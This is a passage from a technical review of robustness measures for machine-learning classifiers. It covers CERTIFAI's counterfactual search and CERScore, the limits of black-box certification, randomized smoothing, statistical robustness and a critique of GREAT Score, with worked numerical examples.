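Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the idea of explaining automated decisions through counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) traces their approach to the philosopher David Lewis. For Lewis, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true if Q holds in the closest possible world where S holds. For a classifier, the closest world with a different decision is the nearest input on the other side of the decision boundary.

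To find that input, Wachter and colleagues minimise a sum of two terms, which Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, write as

(f(x′) − s)² + λ d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's numerical score, s is the score the person needs, d is the distance from the original input x to the candidate x′, and λ sets the weight given to distance. The first term pushes the candidate towards the desired outcome, and the second keeps it close to the original. Despite the paper's title, Pawelczyk and colleagues class this as a gradient-based method. The person receiving the explanation does not need to see inside the model, but the search uses its gradients.

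Sharma and colleagues object that this method can handle categorical features only by trying each value in turn, and that two later methods work only for linear models. CERTIFAI replaces the gradients with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates through random variation and selection.

### The genetic search

For one input, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Generate random inputs and keep those that the model classifies differently from the original.
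2. Calculate the fitness of each candidate, defined as 1 divided by its distance from the original.
3. Select the fittest candidates.
4. Mutate some of them by changing some feature values arbitrarily. The mutation probability is 0.2.
5. Cross some of them by swapping feature values between candidates. The crossover probability is 0.5.
6. Query the model on the new candidates and remove any that receive the original decision.
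7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for a fixed number of generations, then return the fittest candidate.

For a targeted search, the algorithm also removes candidates outside the desired class. It uses only the predicted labels, even if the model also returns scores.

The linear example from earlier shows what one generation might look like. The margin is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the original input is (3, 4) and the true minimum distance is 4 in ℓ2. Suppose the population contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose margins are −1 and −2, so both are counterfactuals. Their distances are 4.24 and 4.47, and their fitnesses are 0.236 and 0.224. Swapping their second coordinates produces (0, 0) and (1, 1). The point (0, 0) is a counterfactual, but at distance 5 it is farther away than both parents. The point (1, 1) is only 3.61 away, but its margin is 2, so it keeps the original classification and the algorithm removes it. Without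 this check, the population would drift towards the original input, which has the highest possible fitness. Mutating (0, 1) to (0.3, 1) gives a counterfactual with a margin of −0.1 and a distance of 4.04, within 1 percent of the minimum.

For images, the search is much larger. Sharma and colleagues tested it on MNIST with a small convolutional network that classified 99.46 percent of the test digits correctly. They treated each of the 784 pixels as a feature and used 30,000 candidates and 1,000 generations, so one digit could take up to 30 million predictions. CLEVER in its original setting needs 512,000 gradients per rival class, although each gradient takes more computation than a prediction. Sharma and colleagues show ten digits with their counterfactuals, which look nearly identical to the originals but receive different labels.

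Their general rule sets the population to the square of the number of features, with a maximum of 30,000. For a diabetes dataset with 8 features, the rule gives 64 candidates, but they used 500 and ran the search for 300 generations. They chose the number of generations by trying several values.

Any counterfactual the search returns is valid, but it may not be the nearest one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2020 version of their paper and argue that every practical method that works on arbitrary models with many features has the same limit. They compare their method favourably with Google's What-If Tool, which considers only real data points as counterfactuals. Those points can be far from the original input, and showing them to users may violate someone's privacy.

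### Measuring distance in tables and images

For tabular data, CERTIFAI adds up the absolute changes in the numerical features and the mismatches in the categorical ones. When training data are available, it first divides each numerical change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the feature's values from their median. A $5,000 change in income then counts for less when incomes vary widely. Without this scaling, the result would depend on whether incomes were in dollars or thousands of dollars.

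The two versions of the paper combine the parts differently, which can change which counterfactual is nearest. In 2019, Sharma and colleagues weighted the numerical part by the share of features that are numerical, and the categorical part by the share that are categorical. In the 2020 version, they simply added the two parts. Suppose a loan application has three numerical features and one categorical feature, and an applicant could get the loan by raising their income by 0.75 median absolute deviations or changing their type of employer. Under the 2019 formula, the income change has a distance of 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 and the employer change has a distance of 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, so the employer change is nearer. Under the 2020 formula, the distances are 0.75 and 1, so the income change is nearer. For the same classifier, the applicant's counterfactual distance is three times as large under the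 2020 formula.

For images, CERTIFAI uses the structural similarity index, or SSIM. This index compares corresponding patches of two images by their brightness, contrast and pattern, so it is less affected than a pixel-by-pixel difference by changes that people barely notice. Sharma and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1, where 1 means that the images look the same, and define the distance as

d(x, c) = 1 / SSIM(x, c)

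Since fitness is 1 divided by distance, the search simply looks for the counterfactual with the highest SSIM.

This distance is 1 for identical images, not 0, so what matters in an image score is how far it exceeds 1. The distance also grows faster as SSIM falls. An SSIM of 0.95 gives a distance of 1.05, 0.5 gives 2, and 0.1 gives 10. A few very dissimilar counterfactuals can therefore raise an average a lot.

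The average distance is also hard to convert back into an average similarity, because its reciprocal can be lower than the average SSIM but never higher. Sharma and colleagues convert one network's average distance of 1.17 into an average SSIM of 1/1.17, or 0.85, but the true average could be higher. For example, if two counterfactuals have SSIMs of 1 and 0.5, their distances are 1 and 2. The average distance is 1.5, which converts to an SSIM of 0.67, but the average SSIM is 0.75.

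### From distances to a score

CERScore averages these distances over a set of inputs:

CERScore = E[ d(x, c*) ]

Here c* is the fittest counterfactual for input x, and E is the average over inputs. A higher score means the decisions are harder to change. Sharma and colleagues call CERScore the first robustness score for black-box models, although Brendel and colleagues had already measured distances to the boundary with a label-only attack in 2017. Sharma and colleagues also report that, of three ImageNet networks, the same one is most robust by both CERScore and CLEVER, and the same one is least robust.

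The score depends on the scale of the data, so Sharma and colleagues add a normalised version, NCERScore, for comparisons between datasets. It divides the CERScore by the average distance between two inputs of the same class:

NCERScore = E[ d(x, c*) ] / Σₖ P(class k) E[ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) | both in class k ]

For example, suppose 60 percent of inputs belong to a class whose members are on average 2 units apart, and 40 percent to a class whose members are 1 unit apart. The denominator is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. If the average counterfactual distance is 0.4, the NCERScore is 0.25, so changing a decision means moving an input, on average, a quarter of the typical distance between members of a class. The score can exceed 1. Models tested on the same inputs with the same distance measure have the same denominator, so normalising does not change their ranking.

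### Constraints and the diabetes example

The nearest counterfactual may be an input that could never occur. CERTIFAI therefore lets users fix a feature such as race, or limit a feature to a range. Someone who earns $10,000 could limit the search to incomes between $10,000 and $15,000, so that it does not suggest an income of $900,000. Users can also request several counterfactuals that change different features. For one person predicted to earn $50,000 or less, the search found two counterfactuals with a higher prediction. In one, the person had a bachelor's degree and a managerial job. In the other, the person worked 70 hours a week instead of 50, and in the private sector instead of local government. If the constraints are too tight, the search finds no solution and the tool prompts the user to relax them.

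Sharma and colleagues use a neural network that predicts diabetes risk to show why constraints matter. The data come from the Pima dataset, which holds eight measurements for each of 768 people. For one person at high risk, a constrained search lowers glucose from 115 to 71 and changes nothing else. (Their text gives the reduction as 34, but these figures differ by 44.) Without constraints, the search lowers the person's body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, which is not feasible for a living adult. For a second person, the constrained search lowers glucose from 168 to 89, while the unconstrained one raises age from 34 to 44.

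Sharma and colleagues call the change in body mass index (25.2) smaller than the change in glucose (44). This is true of the raw numbers, but body mass index varies much less between people than glucose does, so dividing each change by its feature's median absolute deviation could reverse the order.

Constraints also affect the robustness score, because removing candidates can only increase the true minimum distance or leave it unchanged. The appropriate score depends on the inputs the model might receive. An attacker who can type any number into a form can enter a body mass index of 10.1, so the unconstrained distance is relevant. If a clinic measures its patients, the model will never receive such an input, and counting it makes the model look more fragile than it is in use. A CERScore for tabular data should therefore be reported with its constraints, much as a CLEVER score should be reported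 with its radius.

### Three models on three datasets

Sharma and colleagues compared a decision tree, a support vector machine and a neural network to show that the score works on models without gradients. A support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and theirs used a kernel that allows curved boundaries. They trained all three models on the Pima data, on a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and 32 features, and on the iris dataset, which has 4 measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. Each cell gives the NCERScore, followed by test accuracy.

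| Classifier | Pima diabetes | Breast cancer | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.074 (73.25%) | 0.081 (95.80%) | 0.132 (95.67%) |
| Support vector machine | 0.387 (81.42%) | 0.121 (96.50%) | 0.235 (95.67%) |
| Neural network | 0.486 (98.61%) | 0.124 (96.50%) | 0.241 (95.67%) |

The neural network scores highest on every dataset, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that the decision tree is the least robust. The tree scores well below the other two models on every dataset, including iris, where all three are equally accurate. A plot of two iris features supports this, since the tree's boundaries run closer to the data points. But the neural network leads the support vector machine by only 0.003 on breast cancer and 0.006 on iris, and the paper reports no confidence intervals, so these two results are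 best treated as ties.

The Pima results are doubtful for another reason. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) trained five small neural networks on the same dataset and got a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, of between 71 and 74 percent. Balanced accuracy differs from plain accuracy, but a network that gets 98.61 percent of this test set right would score highly on both. One possible explanation is that some test examples were also in the training data. The largest differences in the table therefore come from its least reliable column. Sharma and colleagues link the tree's low Pima score to its low accuracy, so the Pima scores may partly reflect how well each model fits the data.

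The comparison also assumes that the search works equally well on all three kinds of model. If it tends to stop further from the boundary on neural networks than on trees, the networks will score higher for that reason alone. This ambiguity led Weng and colleagues to look for a score that doesn't require an attack. A direct test would calculate the exact minimum distance for small models of each kind and compare it with the distance the search finds.

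### The Certifai toolkit

CognitiveScale, where two of CERTIFAI's three authors worked, turned the method into a commercial product, Cortex Certifai. CognitiveScale (2019) announced it on 16 September 2019 as a way to find and score vulnerabilities in almost any black-box model. The toolkit needs a dataset and a model that answers queries over the web, and the model can be written in any programming language. The original algorithm also handles images, but *Certifai* (Henderson, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) describes the toolkit as limited to tabular data.

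The toolkit scores each model for performance, robustness, fairness and explainability. Its overall trust score, ATX, is a weighted average of these four scores, and the user can change the weights. An accurate but fragile model can therefore have the same ATX as a less accurate but more robust one.

The toolkit can also score models that predict a number instead of a class. The user chooses a threshold, such as a credit score of 650, and the search looks for the smallest change that moves the prediction across it.

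CognitiveScale's *Certifai Algorithm Primer* explains that the toolkit's robustness score starts from the same average counterfactual distance. The search favours counterfactuals that change few features, because they are easier to explain. A counterfactual with many small changes may be nearer, so the reported distance can overstate the model's robustness. The toolkit can also convert the normalised distance to a scale from 0 to 100, using a formula the company keeps secret. A larger distance always gives a higher score, so the scores rank models in the same order as the distances. But a model that scores 80 isn't necessarily twice as robust as one that scores 40, and outsiders cannot recover the distance from the score.

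CognitiveScale's advice on using the score is not entirely consistent. *Robustness* suggests that compliance officers might approve models above a certain threshold, but *Interpret Scan Results for Data Scientists* recommends no specific threshold and advises users to set their own to suit their case. The second position is easier to defend because the distance depends on the data, the features and the constraints.

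CognitiveScale no longer maintains the Certifai toolkit. Tecnotree (2022), a Finnish supplier of software for telecoms operators, announced that it had bought CognitiveScale's intellectual property, including Certifai, on 10 December 2022. On 15 April 2024 an administrator archived CognitiveScale's public code collection, including the Certifai examples, and marked it as no longer maintained. In its marketing, Tecnotree still lists Certifai as a tool for trust, fairness and governance, and describes its own platforms as compliant with responsible AI principles "through CertifAI". Anyone can still compute a CERScore by implementing the published algorithm, but should not expect the results to match the toolkit's scores.

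### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

CERScore treats each counterfactual as an adversarial example, and a model with distant counterfactuals as hard to fool. Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name", though they thought that many adversarial examples were unrealistic inputs. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also call the two formally equivalent. In their view, the two differ in meaning, because a loan applicant can understand "your income would need to be $5,000 higher", but a list of changes to pixel values explains nothing to a person.

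Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example must also be misclassified. He imagines a perfect classifier of handwritten digits. It still has counterfactuals, because for any image of a 3 there is a nearest image that it classifies as a 9. But that image really is a 9, so the classifier has no adversarial examples.

His loan example illustrates the same distinction. An applicant who would get the loan with a higher salary has found a counterfactual, and the bank may be right to treat the two salaries differently. If the applicant could get the loan by claiming to have two more pets, that would be an adversarial example, because pets should not matter.

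A smaller difference, according to Freiesleben, is that a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different decision, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough to the original for the attacker's purpose. Many of the inputs that CERTIFAI finds would not meet this stricter definition of a counterfactual.

He concludes that measuring robustness with counterfactuals, as Sharma and colleagues propose, will not work for tabular data. This seems to follow from his account of misclassification. Images have so many dimensions that the training data cover only a tiny part of the space, and examples of different classes are far apart. The classifier is therefore likely to be unreliable on the nearest image it labels differently. In a table with a few meaningful features, the nearest counterfactual is more often a case that deserves a different decision. A low CERScore may then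 mean only that many applicants are close to a sensible cutoff.

This is a good objection to describing a high score as "harder to fool", but it doesn't make the distance itself wrong. The objection applies equally to CLEVER, which doesn't check whether the boundary is in the right place. For tabular data, an evaluator could partly address this by letting only irrelevant features vary, such as the number of pets. Any counterfactual found this way would be an error by the model.

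Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the methods themselves. For a linear model with weights w, they derive the change that Wachter's method makes. When distance is the squared ℓ2 norm, it simplifies to

δ = (s − f(x)) w / (‖w‖² + λ)

As λ approaches zero, with the target s at the boundary, this becomes the DeepFool step. In the linear example, f(x) is 20 and w is (3, 4), so the change approaches (−2.4, −3.2), the same step as before. With λ = 25, the change is only (−1.2, −1.6), which leaves the margin at 10 and the decision unchanged. Counterfactual explanation and adversarial attack therefore lead to the same point here if the penalty on distance is small enough for the search to reach the boundary.

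They also tested real data on income, bail decisions and credit, using logistic regression and neural networks. For each input, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical order. For neural networks on the bail data, Wachter's method had a correlation of 0.93 with the CW attack and 0.97 with DeepFool, but only 0.71 with an attack that uses a generative model to keep its inputs realistic. That attack had an almost perfect correlation, 1.00, with a counterfactual method restricted in the same way. The rankings thus depended more on whether a method was restricted to realistic inputs than on whether it was designed for explanation or attack.

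These results give limited support to Sharma and colleagues' use of counterfactuals as adversarial examples in the mathematical sense. The correlations show that the methods change the same features, but they do not show whether the methods find equally short distances. All features were free to change, so the results may not hold once users add constraints. The comparison also did not include CERTIFAI's genetic search.

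### Robust models and robust explanations

In work on counterfactual explanations, "robustness" often means instead that a counterfactual stays valid after the model changes. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that $5,000 more income would secure a loan, then retrains its model before the applicant reaches that income. The explanation is robust if the new model also approves the loan at that income. This is a property of the counterfactual and a set of possible future models, whereas CERScore describes a single fixed model.

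Kostrzewa and Zięba tested this second kind of robustness on four tabular datasets. They trained five neural networks per dataset, generated counterfactuals with eight methods, and checked these counterfactuals against 200 changed versions of each network. They made these versions with eight kinds of change, such as retraining on resampled data, using a different architecture or slightly shifting the parameters. Counterfactuals from Wachter's method stayed valid in 52 to 68 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. The most robust method, a strict setting of RobX, reached 100 percent after rounding on all four datasets, but its counterfactuals were much further from the original inputs.

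The two aims conflict. A counterfactual just across the boundary gives the tightest upper bound on the minimum distance, but even a slight shift of the boundary can make it invalid. One deep inside the other class is a safer recommendation but a poor measure of the model's robustness. On the diabetes data, the average distance was 0.447 with Wachter's method and 2.316 with the strict setting of RobX. Both methods used the same inputs and networks, so scoring by the average RobX distance would have made the networks look about five times as robust as scoring by Wachter's.

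On the same diabetes inputs, a method designed to withstand small parameter changes found counterfactuals at an average distance of 0.276, so even the distances from Wachter's method were on average at least 62 percent larger than the minimum.

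## The demand for a guarantee instead of an estimate

### An estimate of a bound

Goodfellow (2018) objects in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." CLEVER is meant to indicate a safe distance, so a score above the minimum distance to an adversarial example is dangerous because it overstates the classifier's robustness.

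Suppose an image has a CLEVER score of 0.8, and the best attack finds a counterfactual at distance 1.1. If 0.8 were a true lower bound, the minimum distance would lie between 0.8 and 1.1. But the score is only an estimate of that bound, so the minimum distance could be 0.1. The attack proves that the minimum is at most 1.1, and the score adds no further guarantee.

A defender needs a guarantee about every change below a given size, including those nobody has tried, because an attacker needs only one that works. Testing attacks cannot provide this guarantee, and Goodfellow argues that sampling gradients cannot either. He constructs a fragile classifier whose sampled gradients are almost always zero. A user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the model is robust or the estimate is wrong. A developer who tries many defences and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to select overestimates.

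### Why queries alone cannot certify

A more basic problem with counterfactual search is that no finite set of queries can guarantee a robustness radius, however good the search. Suppose an auditor queries a classifier f at finitely many inputs and certifies that no change smaller than r alters the decision at x₀. Let z be any point within distance r of x₀ that the auditor did not submit. Some small ball around z contains none of the submitted inputs. Let f′ be a classifier that assigns a label other than f(x₀) inside that ball and agrees with f everywhere else. The auditor would get the same answers from f′ and issue the same certificate, which would be false. Since z can be arbitrarily close to x₀, no positive radius is safe to certify. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because both classifiers give the same answers.

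Random queries don't help much either. If there are a million non-overlapping balls within distance r of x₀ and an auditor makes 1,000 queries, at least one ball has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a query. If f′ differs from f only in that ball, the auditor will almost certainly miss the difference.

An ordinary neural network can behave like f′. In a ReLU network with d inputs, 2d + 1 extra units (1,569 for MNIST) are enough to add a spike of any height and width around z. Digital images are finite in number, so an auditor could in principle try all of those near the original, but if each of the 784 pixels may move up or down by one brightness level, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ such images, or about 10³⁷⁴.

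Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, reach the same conclusion for a more general problem. They ask how far from an input an explanation of the model's decision stays accurate, and robustness is the special case in which the explanation is constant. They write that a finite number of queries to an arbitrary model can only aim to certify a region approximately. If a share F of the region fails, the chance that Q uniformly random queries all miss it is at most exp(−QF). With 10,000 queries, this is about 0.00005 when F is one in a thousand, but when F is one in a million, the queries miss the failures about 99 percent of the time. The auditor does not know F in advance. Dhurandhar and colleagues also knew of no method that certifies an unmodified model from queries alone.

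### What makes certification possible

A certificate therefore needs information beyond the answers to queries, such as a proven Lipschitz constant. If the margin cannot change faster than 5 per unit of distance, a single query that returns a margin of 20 certifies a distance of 4, as in the linear example. The constant rules out narrow spikes, since bringing the margin from 20 to zero within a distance of 0.1 would take a slope of 200. But calculating the constant requires white-box access, so an auditor without that access has to trust someone else's calculation.

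Developers can make the calculation easy by designing the network around it. In an ordinary network, multiplying the layers' constants usually gives far too high a figure. With 50 layers that have a constant of 1.5 each, the product is about 640 million. But as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* explains, orthogonal weight matrices and the ReLU function each have a constant of exactly 1. A network built only from these has a constant of at most 1, however deep it is. The difference between two outputs can then change by at most √2 per unit of ℓ2 distance, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales up Lipschitz-based certification to models with a billion parameters.

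Knowing the kind of classifier can also be enough. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies when a third-party auditor can certify a classifier from its labels alone. The auditor knows that the classifier belongs to some class H, such as all classifiers that divide the plane with a straight line. Each input x has a set U(x) of allowed inputs, for example all points within distance 1. The robust loss at x is 1 if any point in U(x), including x itself, gets a label other than the true label of x, and 0 otherwise.

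Their auditor estimates the average robust loss, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, either as given or after some allowed change. This estimate describes a population of inputs and doesn't give a safe radius for each one. The class H is certifiable if some algorithm can estimate this share to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every classifier in H and every distribution of inputs. The numbers of sampled inputs and queries may depend only on ε and δ.

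Whether this is possible depends on the norm. For straight boundaries in the plane and changes of up to 1 in ℓ1, the allowed set is a diamond with four corners. Any straight line that cuts into the diamond either separates a corner from the centre or passes through a corner, so the auditor needs only five labels per input, one for the centre and one for each corner. In the linear example, the ℓ1 distance from (3, 4) to the boundary is 5. A diamond of radius 4 has all its corners on the same side as the centre, while a diamond of radius 6 has a corner at (3, −2), where the margin is −4. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, 738 inputs are enough to estimate the share to within 0.05 with 95 percent probability, which takes 3,690 queries.

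In ℓ2 the allowed set is a disc, which has no corners, and Ashtiani and colleagues show that certification is impossible. With finitely many labels, an auditor cannot always distinguish a line that cuts a thin sliver off the disc from one that just misses it. Their proof covers only auditors that do not choose queries at random. Certification becomes possible again if the auditor may give either answer when the nearest change of decision lies between distance 1 and 1 + γ. The auditor can then replace the disc with a polygon that fits between the circles of radius 1 and 1 + γ, which needs 8 corners for γ = 0.1 and 23 for γ = 0.01. The number of points needed to enclose an ℓ2 ball in this way grows exponentially with the dimension, whereas an ℓ1 ball in 784 dimensions has only 1,568 corners.

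Even this tolerant version fails for some very simple classes. Ashtiani and colleagues give the example of classifiers that each label a single point of the plane 1 and every other point 0. An auditor can always miss that point, for the same reason it can miss the ball around z.

Their general condition is that a finite witness set exists, which is a set of points near x whose labels determine, for each classifier in H, whether its decision changes within U(x). Such a set exists if U(x) has only finitely many smallest pieces that a classifier in H can separate off, because querying one point in each piece is then enough. None of their examples is a neural network. With unrestricted weights and enough units, a network can separate off an arbitrarily small piece almost anywhere.

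This work also shows what a counterfactual search would need to certify robustness. Ashtiani and colleagues call an attack perfect if it finds a decision-changing input whenever one exists in the allowed set. If a perfect attack finds nothing, that proves no such input exists. The genetic search behind CERScore does not have this property.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the limit on queries by changing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an input and ask which class the original classifier f returns most often. That class is the decision of a new, smoothed classifier. If f returns it with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 size below

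R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

alters the smoothed decision. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed variable has a 99 percent chance of falling less than 2.326 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.326, or about 0.58. With p = 0.9 it falls to 0.32.

The proof looks for the classifier whose p would fall fastest as the input moves. This worst case has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. A step of length t towards it lowers the probability to

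Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ )

which stays above one half as long as t is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). So Φ⁻¹(p) behaves like a margin that cannot fall faster than 1/σ per unit of distance. The radius is thus a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, just as in CLEVER, but here the noise fixes the constant in advance and nobody has to estimate it from gradients.

In the linear example, the input is at distance 4 from the boundary. With σ = 2, the noise moves the input across the boundary only if it exceeds two standard deviations toward it, so p = Φ(2), or about 0.977. The radius is 2 × 2 = 4, exactly the distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues show that this holds for every linear classifier with two classes, and that smoothing leaves such a classifier's decisions unchanged.

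For other classifiers, the original and smoothed versions can differ. The classifiers f and f′ from earlier disagree only in a tiny ball near x₀. Noise almost never lands in that ball, so both have nearly the same p and receive nearly the same radius. The certificate is correct for both smoothed classifiers, but the radius does not apply to f′ itself, which still changes its decision right next to x₀. Randomized smoothing is therefore a black-box certificate in that it needs only labels, but it does not certify the model the auditor queried.

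Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower confidence bound on that class's probability. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The chance that it returns a false radius is at most 0.1 percent. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound on p is about 0.989. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is then 0.57, compared with 0.58 if the observed 0.99 were used as p.

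The number of samples also limits how large the radius can be. Even if every copy gets the same class, n samples show only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n) at this level of confidence. With σ = 0.25, this limits the radius to about 0.38 for 100 samples and 0.95 for 100,000. These limits apply even to a classifier that gives every input the same class, whose minimum distance is infinite.

### The cost of smoothing and recent progress

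On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as the original classifier, certifying one image took 110 seconds on a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. CLEVER took 42 minutes per rival class on an older card; smoothing is faster because it needs fewer samples and no gradients. Its larger drawback is that it reduces accuracy. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

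| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

More noise permits larger radii but hides more of the image. Users also have to run the smoothed classifier, not just certify it. With 100 noisy copies per prediction, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image, and the classifier abstained on 12 percent of images, compared with 1 percent when they used 10,000 copies.

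Researchers disagree about how well smoothing works in high dimensions. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, so σ and the radius can grow with the resolution. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) studies how smoothing shrinks the regions that belong to a class. For a bounded region, the largest radius that any σ can certify falls as the dimension rises, and with enough noise the region vanishes. The two arguments rest on different assumptions. Extra pixels in a larger photograph are partly redundant, so the noise averages out, but the bounded-region example has no such redundancy.

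Smoothing works poorly on a classifier that wasn't trained on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise added to the images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes the usual alternative of placing a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The certificate then covers the smoothed combination of denoiser and classifier. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, make good denoisers. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combines one with a pre-trained ImageNet classifier that labels 88.6 percent of ordinary validation images correctly. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), denoising with diffusion models has achieved state-of-the-art results with off-the-shelf components.

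Other recent work refines the radius itself. The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) treats all rival classes as one, so it certifies nothing when p is one half or less. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the general formula, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the runner-up's probability, can still give a radius. If the top class has probability 0.4 and the runner-up 0.1, the radius is 0.13 for σ = 0.25.

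An average of valid certificates can still be a poor score. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. A classifier that always answers "cat", for example, is right on a tenth of a balanced ten-class dataset. Its radius on those images is limited only by the number of samples, and that limit rises in proportion to σ. Sun and colleagues also found that training methods which raised the average made models less robust on hard images. The team reached the best average radius on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard images and concentrating on easy ones. CERScore is also an average and can mislead in the same way.

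Some users can't accept even a small probability of error. *LipNeXt* argues that false certificates make smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses even at a rate below 0.1 percent, and that reducing the rate takes many more samples. This standard seems too strict for most purposes, since with smoothing the user chooses the error rate and knows what it is. CLEVER doesn't give the user a known error rate.

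### Statistical robustness

Another way to get a guarantee from queries is to estimate an easier quantity. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* estimates the probability that a random change to the input alters the classifier's decision, instead of the size of the smallest change that does.

The simplest way to bound a classifier's failure rate statistically is to draw 10,000 random perturbations from a chosen distribution and count the failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing none is (1 − q)^10,000, which drops below 5 percent once q exceeds about 0.0003. So if none fail, the failure rate is at most 0.0003 with 95 percent confidence. This holds for any classifier, however irregular, and requires only its predicted labels.

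Random testing doesn't measure the worst case, which in high dimensions can be very different from the typical case. Suppose a classifier of CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, has a flat boundary at distance 1. Nearly all random steps of length 10 run almost parallel to that boundary. A typical step moves only about 0.18 towards or away from it, and about one in 70 million crosses it. The classifier would almost certainly pass all 10,000 tests, although an attacker could change its decision with a step a tenth as long.

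Smoothing can give a certified radius from much the same test. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.18 also has a typical length of about 10 in this space. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same class, the probability p of that class under the noise is at least 0.9997 with 95 percent confidence, which certifies a radius of about 0.62 for the smoothed classifier. For the original classifier, the same results only limit how often it fails under this noise.

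When failures are rare, simple counting needs too many samples, so *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* uses multi-level splitting, which approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. The method works on larger networks than formal verification does, and any failure it finds is real. If it finds none, the conclusion is only statistical. Cohen and colleagues chose not to use the method to estimate p because it appeared to lack a formal high-probability guarantee.

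Statistical robustness is the right measure when nobody chooses the changes on purpose, as with sensor noise. *RoMA* (2021) states this assumption, referring to "non-malicious adversaries". *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) finds that the risk under random changes can differ greatly from both the ordinary error rate and the risk under attack. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) propose a statistical measure that treats the network as a black box, but it bounds the network's mean squared error, not the chance that its decision changes.

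### GREAT Score

In *GREAT Score* (2023), Li, Chen and Ho aim for a certificate that needs only output confidences and one query per image. Pin-Yu Chen is also one of CLEVER's authors, and the paper acknowledges that CLEVER's score "is not a certified local radius". The images come from a generative model, which turns random numbers into new images that resemble its training data. The score is calculated as follows:

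1. Choose a class at random and generate an image of it.
2. Query the classifier for its confidence in each class, between 0 and 1.
3. Subtract the highest confidence in any other class from the confidence in the correct class, and replace a negative result with 0.
4. Multiply by √(π/2), or about 1.25.
5. Average the results over all generated images.

An image with confidences of 0.90 for the correct class and 0.05 for the runner-up scores 1.07. Li and colleagues present the average score as a certified lower bound on the average minimum distance in ℓ2. Even if this were correct, the guarantee would cover only the average over the generator's images and would not give a safe distance for any real photograph.

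However, the proof misapplies a result from smoothing. If a function with values between 0 and 1 is averaged over Gaussian noise, the average cannot change faster than √(2/π) per unit shift in its input. In GREAT Score, the Gaussian variable is the generator's random input, but the proof applies this limit to shifts in the generated image. A classifier whose confidences are always 0 or 1 is a counterexample, because every image it classifies correctly scores 1.25, even one only 0.01 from the boundary.

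Any developer can get close to this case by multiplying the network's outputs by a large constant before converting them to confidences. No decision changes, so the minimum distances stay the same, but the score rises. Li and colleagues adjust the outputs in a similar way when they calibrate the score. For one CIFAR-10 model, calibration raised the score from 0.507 to 1.216. Both values are below the average CW distance of 1.859, but this was only observed in these models and does not follow from the theorem.

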